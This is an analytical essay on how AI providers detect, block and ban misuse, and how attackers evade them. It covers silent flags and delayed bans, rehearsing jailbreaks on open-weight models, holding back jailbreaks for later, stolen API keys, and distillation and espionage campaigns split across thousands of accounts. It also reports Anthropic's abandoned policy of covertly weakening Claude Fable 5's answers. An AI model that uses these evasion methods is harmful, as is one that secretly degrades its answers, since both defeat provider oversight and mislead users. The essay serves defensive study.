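In the middle row, each block halves the chance that the attacker's later requests trigger a flag, from 50 per cent to 25 and then 12.5. These numbers are invented, but they show that visible blocks work better against an attacker who learns nothing, while silent flags work better against one who learns fast, especially in a long campaign.

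Even when silent flags lead to an attacker's ban, they let through answers that visible blocks would have stopped. The third flag comes at the sixth request on average, so an attacker who faces silent flags gets an average of six answers. With visible blocks, the average is three if the attacker doesn't learn from them. That difference may be acceptable for spam, but not for a weapons project in which a few answers could matter. The calculation also assumes that the ban is final, but an attacker who can open another account learns from the ban.

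### Repeated probing of image classifiers

Before chatbots were widely used, researchers studied how much evidence repeated probing leaves. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) examines attacks that alter a picture slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. An attacker who can't inspect the classifier submits thousands of similar pictures and watches how the label changes.

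The researchers' monitor compares each picture's embedding with those of earlier pictures from the same account. It raises an alarm when the average distance to the 50 most similar ones falls below a limit, set so that 0.1 per cent of ordinary pictures would trigger an alarm. The attacker loses an account with each alarm, so the number of alarms before a success is also the number of accounts the attack needs.

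Two standard attacks always succeeded eventually, but one triggered 288 alarms on average and the other 6,377. Both averaged one alarm for about every 51 pictures. That is close to the maximum, because the monitor needs 50 earlier pictures for comparison and can clear its records after each alarm. The researchers then trained a model to disguise the pictures without changing their labels. With the pictures disguised, the attack succeeded 76 per cent of the time and triggered 97 alarms per success.

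Ninety-seven accounts may not be much of an obstacle, since getting that many fake accounts past a phone check would cost about $25 at the average US price. Chen and colleagues calculate that an attacker who instead avoided alarms by waiting for the provider to delete old pictures would need more than a year if the provider kept them for 100 hours. Later work, including *Blacklight* (2020), *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) and *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026), found that such monitors can miss much of an attack, are weaker against attackers who adapt or use several accounts, and may flag innocent people who submit similar pictures.

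The comparison with AI misuse is imperfect because someone misusing a chatbot may gain from every answer, while someone attacking an image classifier gains little until they find a picture that fools it. The classifier's provider can therefore watch the attacker for a while with little risk.

### Delayed bans

An attacker can learn from a ban by looking at what they did just before it. Makers of online games often ban cheaters in waves so that the cheaters can't tell which act got them caught.

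Chen and colleagues calculated how much the timing of a ban could reveal about their monitor. If bans are immediate, an efficient attacker learns about 5.6 bits from each account, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. The provider could instead delay each ban until the account's request count reaches the next power of two. Any account caught between its 65th and 128th request would then lose access at the 128th, and the attacker couldn't tell which request triggered the ban. With this delay, each ban reveals at most 4.4 bits if no account makes more than about a million requests.

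The delay also helps the attacker because an account caught at its 65th request can still make 63 more, so an attack might need only half as many accounts. The researchers consider a shorter delay, which gives the attacker at most 10 per cent more requests and reduces the number of accounts needed from 97 to 88. But each ban could then reveal up to 6.7 bits, more than the efficient attacker learns from an immediate ban, so the shorter delay may hide very little.

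On an AI service, 63 extra requests could be enough to finish a project. A provider can avoid this by blocking dangerous requests immediately and delaying only the ban. The attacker would still see each block, but wouldn't know how many blocks lead to a ban or which ones counted. This makes structuring harder, because the attacker can't tell when to abandon an account. But someone banned by mistake may not know which request to explain in an appeal. The provider could reduce this problem by giving the reason for the ban without revealing exactly what triggered it.

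### The dispute over hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic tried a policy of silently weakening Claude Fable 5's answers to requests about building frontier AI models, but abandoned it a day later. Fable openly handed requests about hacking and biology to a weaker model. thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the original policy, which proposed methods such as modifying the user's prompt. Anthropic estimated that the policy would affect 0.03 per cent of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1 per cent of organizations.

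According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company worried about speeding up other developers who might lack comparable safeguards. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the covert limits angered open-model researchers and some AI safety experts who usually side with the company. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* adds that critics feared the policy would prevent academics from testing the model properly.

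Anthropic initially chose hidden limits because it could target them more narrowly and release the model sooner, with very few false positives. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's reasoning: "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust". Anthropic later apologized and replaced the hidden limits with a visible switch to Claude Opus 4.8.

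Secrecy has a real advantage, because when attackers can see each decision, a provider may need to block more requests near the boundary, including harmless ones. Anthropic calls this extra caution a "safety margin" in its account of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and says it made the margin wider than for earlier models. In biology, a writer for Understanding AI asked "What is protein?" the day after Fable's launch and was switched to the weaker model.

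The estimate of 0.03 per cent understates the harm done by hidden limits. Once users know that the provider may secretly weaken an answer, anyone in the affected field has reason to wonder whether a poor answer was deliberate. A researcher comparing models can't tell whether one scored low because it is less capable or because the provider weakened its answers. Users might tolerate more secrecy when it is meant to stop people from making weapons, but honest virologists would then have the same doubt about the answers they get.

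### What providers tell users now

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says that users now see a notice when a safeguard switches them to another model, along with a label naming the model that answered. Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation. The notice matters because the classifiers also check files, search results and stored memories, so a user can trigger a switch with text they didn't write. The page suggests editing the message before trying again, which is good advice for honest users but also encourages attackers to experiment.

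According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5 and 5.5 block attempts to extract their internal reasoning instead of giving a weaker answer. API requests get a refusal with a reason unless the developer has set up a fallback model.

Visibility also depends on the product through which people use the model. According to a reply in the forum thread *Is there any indication within Cursor when Fable 5 falls back*, the coding tool Cursor continued to show "Fable 5" after Anthropic had switched the request to Opus. Users could discover the change only in their usage or billing records, so they could easily miss a switch that Anthropic considers visible.

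Anthropic also charges a small amount for requests that its classifiers refuse before any answer begins, if they concern biology, frontier AI development or attempts to copy the model's abilities. Cybersecurity requests refused at that stage are free. Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that the three charged categories have the fewest false positives. The charge works without linking accounts, but it probably matters only to someone making a very large number of attempts.

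OpenAI's early switching was less visible. When it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, it sent suspicious cybersecurity requests to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says that only a test version of its command-line tool displayed a notice at that point, and that notices in other products would follow within days. Some users' requests were therefore switched without notice for a short time because the other notices weren't ready.

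OpenAI's current API rules rely more on temporary loss of access. According to its *Cybersecurity checks*, an organization that exceeds a threshold of suspicious activity may lose access to a model and receive a specific error code. If the organization gives each end user an identifier, OpenAI can restrict only the person responsible, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, everyone in the organization may lose access. OpenAI refers to a seven-day period for these restrictions, and a customer who thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can ask for access back sooner. The rules don't give the thresholds, so an attacker can't learn from them how much activity is safe.

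According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, an organization that repeatedly triggers high-risk classifications with GPT-5 or later models gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, OpenAI cuts off its access. The delay gives an honest business time to find the customer causing the problem, but an attacker who set up the business can use it to prepare a replacement.

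Telling users about a block doesn't guarantee that they can get a mistaken one reversed. OpenAI says that feedback on a wrongly blocked answer does not immediately remove checks on the account, and directs users with repeated problems to its support team. When it blocks an individual identifier, all future GPT-5 requests with that identifier fail, and OpenAI says it cannot currently reverse this for one person. It also tells businesses to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. An innocent customer may therefore stay blocked, while a determined attacker can look for another business that offers the same model.

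## Rehearsal on models that nobody monitors

Someone who practises on an open-weight model on their own computer can learn from failures without leaving a trace with any provider. If they later turn to a monitored service, they may fail less often and need its help with fewer steps, so a risk of being stopped that would otherwise end most campaigns may end very few.

### Fewer failures and fewer steps

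In the ten-step example with *p* = 0.2 and *h* = 0.05, an actor with no practice finishes 16 per cent of the time. If practice gives the actor a better method that raises *p* on the monitored model to 0.6, the chance of finishing rises to 72 per cent.

The open model can also do some of the work itself. If it completes seven steps and the actor needs the monitored model for only three, the chance of finishing is 58 per cent even if *p* stays at 0.2. With both advantages, the chance is 91 per cent.

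| Preparation | Expected failures on the monitored model | Chance of finishing at *h* = 0.05 | Stopping risk needed to keep the chance at 16% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 16% | 0.05 |
| Practice raises *p* to 0.6 | 6.7 | 72% | 0.30 |
| Only three steps need the monitored model | 12 | 58% | 0.21 |
| Both | 2 | 91% | Impossible |

In the last row, 22 per cent of actors (0.6³) would pass all three steps on the first try, so they would finish even if the provider ended each campaign at the first failure. Actors who need fewer answers also give monitors fewer successful requests to catch. At a 5 per cent risk per answer, an actor who never fails finishes 90 per cent of the time when they need three answers, up from 63 per cent when they need ten.

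These inputs are invented, and the calculation assumes that the open model always completes its seven steps. The two effects still call for different responses, because a provider can undo the benefit of practice by repairing its safeguards but can't influence steps that never involve its service.

The developer of an open-weight model has little influence over how people use it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that monitoring, classifiers and bans all require control over access, which the developer permanently loses by publishing the weights. Users can often remove the model's trained refusals too. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past this by repeating the request a few times, which carried no risk of being stopped.

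### How far open models lag

In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. For each day, it takes the best open model and finds the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. This test is lenient, and the lag grows to six months if the open model must have the higher estimated score. Epoch AI's estimate for January 2023 to October 2025 was three months.

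Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, later estimated the lag at 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla advocates for open models, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's.

Both estimates of the gap could be too low. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and that companies don't always release their most capable closed models. According to *How far behind are open models*, public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, although private tests may exaggerate it if a hosting company runs a degraded version of the open model.

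In July 2026, AISI estimated that open models lagged by four to seven months in hacking, down from six to ten through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched models released four months earlier on 70 short tasks. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, it got about as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of a model four months older. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports that Lyptus Research put the general lag on offensive tasks at 5.7 months.

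Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the newest estimate, from October 2026, which puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking. The tests differ too much to show whether the gap has widened since July. Z.ai considered GLM-5.3 so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it delayed publishing the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

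An average lag can hide a larger gap on the hardest tasks. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) evaluates Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The testers gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome. It never used one to run code of its choice, the most serious outcome, while the most capable models did so with an average of 20. Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack on a corporate network in one of ten runs, compared with six or seven for the best closed models.

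In other tests, open models came closer to closed ones. A DeepSeek model completed 73 per cent of hacking tasks on average in two simulations by the testing company Vals, while OpenAI's restricted model for trusted partners completed 81 per cent, according to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*.

### When a few months matter

A six-month lag in open models makes no difference to someone whose project needs only what last year's models could do. That person can do all the work on an open model and never risk being stopped by a provider.

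An actor whose project needs the newest capability must either use the monitored service or wait for open models to catch up. Clymer and colleagues measure safeguards by how long they delay an actor, and open models limit that delay. If a downloadable model will offer the same help in six months, the actor doesn't have to spend a year getting past bans. For a patient actor, the lag between monitored and open models may therefore matter more than the risk of being stopped.

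Waiting for an unmonitored model hurts an attacker more when the opportunity can disappear. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers have similar ones without safeguards. A company might fix a software flaw in those months, and an attacker who waited could then no longer exploit it. Dangerous scientific knowledge doesn't expire in this way, so a delay may only postpone the harm.

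Judgements about what open models can't do also go out of date quickly. In July 2026, SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* quoted Drew Dennison of the security company Semgrep as saying that no open-weight model came close to Anthropic's restricted Mythos at turning flaws into working attacks. By the end of October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. The model worked from security fixes that were already public but hadn't yet reached users, which is easier than starting from an unknown flaw. Even so, this is the kind of task Dennison had in mind, and an attacker could attempt it without any provider watching.

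### Carry-over between models

Practice raises *p* only if a method that works on the open model also works on the monitored one. In early tests on closed models from 2023 or before, methods developed on two small open models worked more than 45 per cent of the time on GPT-4 and the first Claude, and more than 85 per cent on GPT-3.5, according to the summary in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026).

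*JailBound* (2026) gives newer figures for methods developed on one of Alibaba's open Qwen models. Average transfer rates to several other Qwen and Llama models ranged from 24 to 57 per cent. Rates for Anthropic's and OpenAI's closed models were in the lowest range, and those for Google's Gemini models fell in between. Methods tuned most aggressively to the practice model tended to transfer less well, perhaps because they exploited its quirks.

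Jailbreaks seem to transfer better between similar models. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) compares 20 open models in 380 pairings and finds that models which represent text in similar ways tend to share weaknesses. No highly similar pair had low transfer. But a jailbreak that works on one model can still fail on another that was trained identically, according to *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026). An attacker also usually can't inspect a closed model to find out which open one it resembles.

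In the ten-step example, suppose a rehearsed method has a one in four chance of carrying over. If it does, *p* is 0.6, and if it doesn't, *p* is back to 0.2. The overall chance of finishing is then about 30 per cent, or 44 per cent if the method carries over half the time. These figures ignore the few failures it would take the actor to find out whether the method carries over.

A bigger obstacle is that practice on an open model doesn't include the provider's classifiers. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) acknowledges that publicly known methods could defeat the trained refusals of most models at the time if no such classifiers protected them. In a public challenge on an earlier version of its classifiers, 339 people got an answer to the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four got answers to all eight. Those four took an estimated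 50 hours on average, and even after seven answers, the last one took at least three more hours. A method that works on one question can therefore fail many times on the next, and on a live service each failure could leave a trace.

### Losing a method to repairs

An attacker whose attempts fail can also lose the use of the method. Anthropic says it can often adjust its classifiers to a new jailbreak within one to ten days. To test this, it divided about 16,000 prompts from an earlier red-teaming exercise by date, then trained a classifier on variations of the first half. The success rate of attacks in the second half fell from 11 per cent to 0.53 per cent. Both halves came from the same exercise, so many of the later attacks were probably similar to the earlier ones, and a new kind of attack might succeed more often.

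Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, but putting it into service can take days. It also produced more false positives on one set of advanced biology questions, where the rate rose from 17.9 to 21.5 per cent. Anthropic expects some methods to get around such repairs entirely and require new defences, which could take weeks or months.

Losing a method can matter as much as being banned. Suppose each failure that doesn't end the campaign has a 20 per cent chance of leading to an immediate repair, which returns *p* to 0.2. For the rehearsed actor who needs all ten steps and has *p* = 0.6, the chance of finishing drops from 72 to 43 per cent, even though the provider bans people no more often. A slower repair helps less because the actor may finish before it happens.

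A provider can fix a jailbreak only if it learns of it. To find jailbreaks, Anthropic relies partly on monitoring, on bounties of up to $26,000 for people who report universal jailbreaks, and on contractors who watch forums and black markets. In 2025 it expected that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. It considered private methods a smaller threat because other people would probably find and report the same methods, and because buying one on the black market risks detection. These were expectations rather than measurements, and they depend on skilled people who find jailbreaks choosing to report them.

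### Saving the best methods for later

*Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that an attacker with a strong jailbreak may do better to save it for a more capable model, because using it now makes it more likely to be discovered and fixed.

The post supports this with a simple model. Let *L* be the method's half-life, the time after which it has a 50 per cent chance of still working. Let *τ* be the time in which AI capability doubles, and assume that each doubling adds the same amount to what the attacker can gain. Compared with using the method today, the expected value of waiting Δ months is

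2^(−Δ/*L*) × (1 + Δ/*τ*),

which is highest at

Δ = *L*/ln 2 − *τ*,

or at zero if that is negative.

With the post's doubling time of 4.3 months, an attacker whose method has a half-life of a year should wait 13 months, which nearly doubles the expected gain. If the half-life is under three months, the attacker should use the method immediately. A provider that finds and blocks methods faster therefore gives attackers a reason to use them early, on weaker models.

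If attackers do hold back, the attacks that providers see today understate what the best attackers can do. The evidence that attackers hold back is thin. The post's author thinks it "reasonably likely" that some well-funded groups stockpile jailbreaks, but cites no known case. The closest comparison is with secret software flaws, which stay undisclosed for a median of about five years. AI safeguards probably change too often for most jailbreaks to last that long. The formula also leaves out impatience, though a criminal who wants money this month may not wait a year for a larger sum.

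Open models make holding back easier, because an attacker can develop a method on them without exposing it. But the only sure way to find out whether the method works on a hosted model is to try it there, which risks losing the account and exposing the method.

### Hardware, skill and other traces

The strongest open models are hard to run privately. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and the set-up Mozilla describes for it uses at least 64 specialised processors. According to Tom's Hardware, the best open model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the top on the index Mozilla used, and the best that fits on one graphics processor scores 23 points below. The four-month lag therefore understates the gap for someone working at home. That person may not have to wait long, though, since Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched frontier performance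 within a year.

Renting hardware or using an open model through a hosting company can leave payment and network records with another business. The host could also monitor requests, although the actor can look for one that doesn't.

Practice also requires enough skill to recognise a good answer. The participants in Anthropic's challenge had a grader that scored their answers, and one question took at least 40 rounds of feedback from it. A novice alone with an open model has no such help and may practise a wrong answer without noticing.

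Work done without a provider can still leave traces at the target. The simulated networks in AISI's tests have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, while an intruder in a real network may face both. In the example where only three steps need the monitored model, if each failure at the other seven carries a 1 per cent risk of discovery by the victim, and *p* is still 0.2, the chance of finishing falls from 58 to 44 per cent. If the risk is 5 per cent, the chance returns to 16 per cent, and the actor gains nothing by moving the work to an open model.

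*DeepSeek Became the Attack Engine Because It Had the Fewest Guardrails* (Callahan, 2026) describes a campaign that shows how such traces can expose an attacker. A Chinese-speaking attacker tried Claude, OpenAI's Codex and several other AI tools for autonomous hacking before choosing DeepSeek, which had the weakest safeguards. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, still traced the campaign.

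## Campaigns that AI providers detected and reported

AI providers have uncovered real campaigns spread over thousands of accounts, so linking accounts can work outside the laboratory. But bans alone rarely ended the largest campaigns, because the organisations behind them had more accounts ready. Most of the public evidence comes from the providers, who can describe only the actors they caught.

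### Copying Claude through 24,000 accounts

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of secretly training their own models on Claude's answers. Training one model on another's outputs is called *distillation*, and companies commonly use it to make smaller versions of their own models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the three companies broke its terms of service and regional restrictions by generating over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

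Many of the requests would have looked harmless to a monitor that checks each request separately. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, which any customer might send. It became suspicious only when hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations. Most of the campaigns' traces therefore came from requests that Claude answered, not from failed attempts.

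Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies copying the model used proxy services, which resell access through large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the requests used for copying with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it.

### How Anthropic linked the accounts

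Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, signs of shared infrastructure and request metadata, which is information sent along with a request. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own services.

The most useful clues differed between campaigns. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar traffic at coordinated times, which suggested that one operator was spreading work across them. Moonshot's operation was harder to recognize because it used hundreds of accounts of several types, but the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's requests was consistent with its published product plans. Anthropic detected that campaign while it was still running, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

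Any one of these clues can have an innocent explanation, but several together are much harder to explain as coincidence. However, Anthropic's post doesn't include the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attributions or find out how often the same method links innocent accounts.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes further campaigns by seven Chinese companies. Its figures show how ordinary each account can look:

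| Company and period | Requests or exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, ten days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 6 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 13 |
| Z.ai, ten days | 770,609 | 273 | 280 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | 860 |

The averages were calculated by simple division, and the true totals per account may be higher because proxy accounts often carry other customers' requests too. Six or 13 requests a day would be normal for almost any customer, so a per-account limit would probably have missed Moonshot and Xiaomi. Alibaba's accounts were much busier. They also shared one fixed prompt, which let Anthropic treat the traffic as a single effort, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026).

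### Returns after bans

Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, and Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Such a ban may not cost the actor much. If each account needed one phone number at the average US price of $0.26, replacing the pool would cost about $1,300.

The three companies that Anthropic named in February also either resumed their campaigns or never stopped. Anthropic counted over 23 million exchanges from Moonshot between May and July, about seven times the February total. It counted 12.1 million from DeepSeek in 14 days of July, about 80 times the February total. MiniMax had set up its own proxy service through a shell company, and Anthropic believes MiniMax used the service to collect training data. Alibaba's campaign was the largest, with over 151 million exchanges in three months.

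These increases don't show how fast the copying grew. Anthropic may have become better at recognizing it, and the February post doesn't give the period each total covers. The traffic had also changed. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek were by then passing some of their own customers' requests to Claude and showing those customers Claude's answers. Still, the figures strongly suggest that bans had not stopped the companies.

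Even a few spare accounts can undo much of the protection that bans provide, and these companies had thousands. Arresting a company's staff would be a more lasting penalty, but US authorities have little power to do that in China.

Failures don't seem to have had serious consequences for attackers either. One company, which Anthropic doesn't name, sent over 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique to extract Claude's hidden reasoning. Claude's safeguards rejected the vast majority, but the company used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. If each failure had carried a one in a thousand risk of ending the testing, the chance of getting through 12,000 failures would have been about six in a million. Even a one in 17,000 risk would have stopped about half of such attempts. Presumably the real risk was smaller, or the company carried on with new accounts.

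Stronger safeguards had more effect on Z.ai. The company tried to copy the hacking abilities of Claude Fable 5, but gave up after the model's cybersecurity safeguards made the results worse. Lowering *p* protected that model, but Z.ai's employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, because they thought those had weaker safeguards.

Anthropic now tries to trace proxy accounts to an organisation and act against them together, instead of banning them one at a time. It can also require identity verification when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that don't comply. It has also made Claude summarise its reasoning, so that stolen transcripts are less useful for training.

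### The dispute over the accusations

Anthropic's February post includes no reply from the three companies. When Anthropic accused Alibaba in June, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times asked Alibaba for comment but had received none by publication. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) instead quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He calls distillation a widely used technique and says the accusations are meant to hold back Chinese competitors. This defends distillation in general but doesn't address the fake accounts. In September, Anthropic accused SenseTime itself of buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude.

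People disagree about what counts as fair practice, and Lichtenberg (2026), writing in Fortune, places the accusations in a long debate about where fraud ends and industry custom begins. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome. In its February post, it uses the campaigns to argue for American export controls on advanced chips.

Other organisations have made similar accusations. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, and Google documented attempts to copy its Gemini models, according to Just Security, a website on national security law. In September 2026, three US agencies named six Chinese companies, five of which also appear in Anthropic's September report. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*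 (2026) lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied by mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, which is puzzling because OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out.

The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, the open-weight model that UK and US testers later evaluated for hacking ability. If they are right, a campaign on a monitored service helped produce a model that people can use without monitoring. It is unclear how much the copied data improved Kimi K3.

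### An espionage campaign against 30 targets

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its programming tool, Claude Code, to break into computer networks. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group, which it calls GTG-1002. According to *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

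The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Their software divided each attack into technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own, then combined the results from many sessions and selected the next step. Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the work. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in.

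The attackers' software therefore had information about the whole operation, while Claude received only separate tasks. Anthropic says that the "sustained nature" of the attack eventually triggered detection, but doesn't explain how it connected the sessions or accounts. The speed of the requests may have helped Anthropic detect the attack, because at its peak the group made thousands of them, often several per second. Anthropic's shorter summary originally said "thousands of requests per second", and the company corrected it the next day.

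Anthropic gives no start date, so outsiders can't tell how long the campaign ran before detection. Some sessions continued work from several days earlier, so it probably lasted at least that long. After detecting the campaign, Anthropic spent ten days finding out how far it extended and banned accounts as it identified them. It doesn't say when it banned the last account, so some attackers may have kept their access for most of that time.

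In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude took two to six hours to go through a victim's database, extract the contents and sort them by intelligence value, while the human operator spent five to 20 minutes on the task. At that speed, even a few days would matter. Anthropic also found evidence that the group had given other teams its access to victims' networks. Banning the group from Claude wouldn't have removed those teams from the networks, which is presumably one reason Anthropic notified the affected organisations during the investigation.

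### Small campaigns and stolen identities

The copying campaigns had to be large because training a model takes many examples. The espionage group also generated heavy traffic by attacking many organisations at once. Someone who needs a few dozen answers leaves far fewer traces for a provider to connect.

Suppose one request in 100,000 contains a clue that links its account to another, such as a reused payment card. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would produce about 130 clues, and DeepSeek's 150,000 would produce one or two. A project with 100 requests would have a 0.1 per cent chance of producing any. The rate is invented, but the contrast between large campaigns and small projects would remain at any rate low enough to make clues rare.

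Providers can still detect a small campaign from the content of its requests. A request for help with a weapon is suspicious on its own, unlike a request to analyse data. Small campaigns are therefore hardest to detect when the actor can split the work into harmless-looking requests, as GTG-1002 did, and needs only a few of them.

An actor can also hide behind a real customer by using a stolen API key, which works like a password and connects a company's software to Claude. Criminals steal these keys from careless owners. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacker attacked European political parties, media organisations and think tanks. According to Anthropic, the hacker ran the campaign entirely on stolen keys for a month and switched between them so that the traffic blended in with the owners' traffic. In another case, criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one stolen key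 for about three weeks.

When an attacker uses a stolen API key, the provider has to separate the attacker's activity from an innocent customer's within one account, rather than connect several accounts to one attacker as usual. Banning the account would cut off the customer, while the attacker could switch to another stolen key. The account records would also lead investigators to the customer at first.

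Identity checks can fail in a similar way. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who got victims to complete real identity checks, then took over their verified sessions.

### What 832 banned accounts show

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers summarized each account's activity and matched the summary to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hacking techniques. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

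The researchers also gave every actor a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds up the actor's threat profile, how much the model contributed to the harm, and the actual or possible damage. Because they add these parts instead of multiplying them, someone who built working malware can score highly even without a known victim. The score measures how concerning a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

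Most actors used Claude to prepare attacks. About two-thirds (560) used it to develop malware, while only 54 used it to move through a network they had already entered. Those 54 averaged a risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Technical skill was a weak guide to risk. The least skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average, and the most skilled about 20, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026).

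The share of actors with at least medium risk rose from 33.5 per cent in the first six months to 56.1 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of this rise. It could explain the whole rise if Anthropic had become about two and a half times better at catching riskier actors relative to low-risk ones. That would be a large change, but Anthropic did improve its classifiers for cyberattacks after it discovered GTG-1002 around the start of the second period. However, the researchers also saw more actors using Claude inside networks they had already entered, which fits a real increase in risk.

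The selection of accounts makes the trend harder to interpret. The 832 are only some of the accounts that Anthropic banned for hacking, and the researchers chose them because their records contained enough detail to identify techniques. Someone who asked only a few careful questions would probably not be included. If investigators collected more detail in the second half of the year, the same behaviour might also have received a higher score.

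The study also can't show how often banned users return. Guru and colleagues refer to the 832 accounts as 832 actors and don't report how many belonged to someone who had been banned before.

Within the sample, heavy use isn't a reliable sign of danger. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 but used 30 techniques; dozens of medium-risk actors used a similar number, and several low-risk actors used more. GTG-1002 stood out because its software let Claude carry out one stage of an attack after another with little human help. The researchers conclude that the highest-risk actors are "not always the loudest or the most prolific", although even this group's activity was sustained enough to trigger detection.

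Anthropic's longer case reports are even more selective. The company says its September cases are the most notable and novel it found, not typical misuse. They show which signals exposed particular campaigns, but not what fraction of campaigns those signals expose. To estimate that fraction, a provider would need to know about campaigns it had missed, perhaps through police investigations, victims' records or red-team test campaigns.

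### Sharing evidence between companies

One provider's logs may contain only part of a campaign. Anthropic found a network of fake dating apps that used Claude to chat under thousands of invented identities and used other companies' models for tasks such as handling images. Anthropic banned the accounts it linked to the operation and sent its findings to those companies, which could then look for the same operator.

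The three US agencies say that the companies behind the copying campaigns deliberately spread their requests across several providers and platforms so that none could see the whole campaign. When a provider blocked them, their software automatically switched to another route. Some requests went through services that offer many models at once and remove information about the user, so the provider received fewer clues.

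The agencies recommend comparing activity across AI developers, cloud platforms and these intermediary services. Anthropic already shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. It credits outside partners with confirming some of its February attributions, but doesn't say which ones. Shared network addresses or account details can quickly become useless if a proxy service replaces them. A description of the prompts may stay useful longer, because an actor who wants the same data has to keep asking for it in some form.

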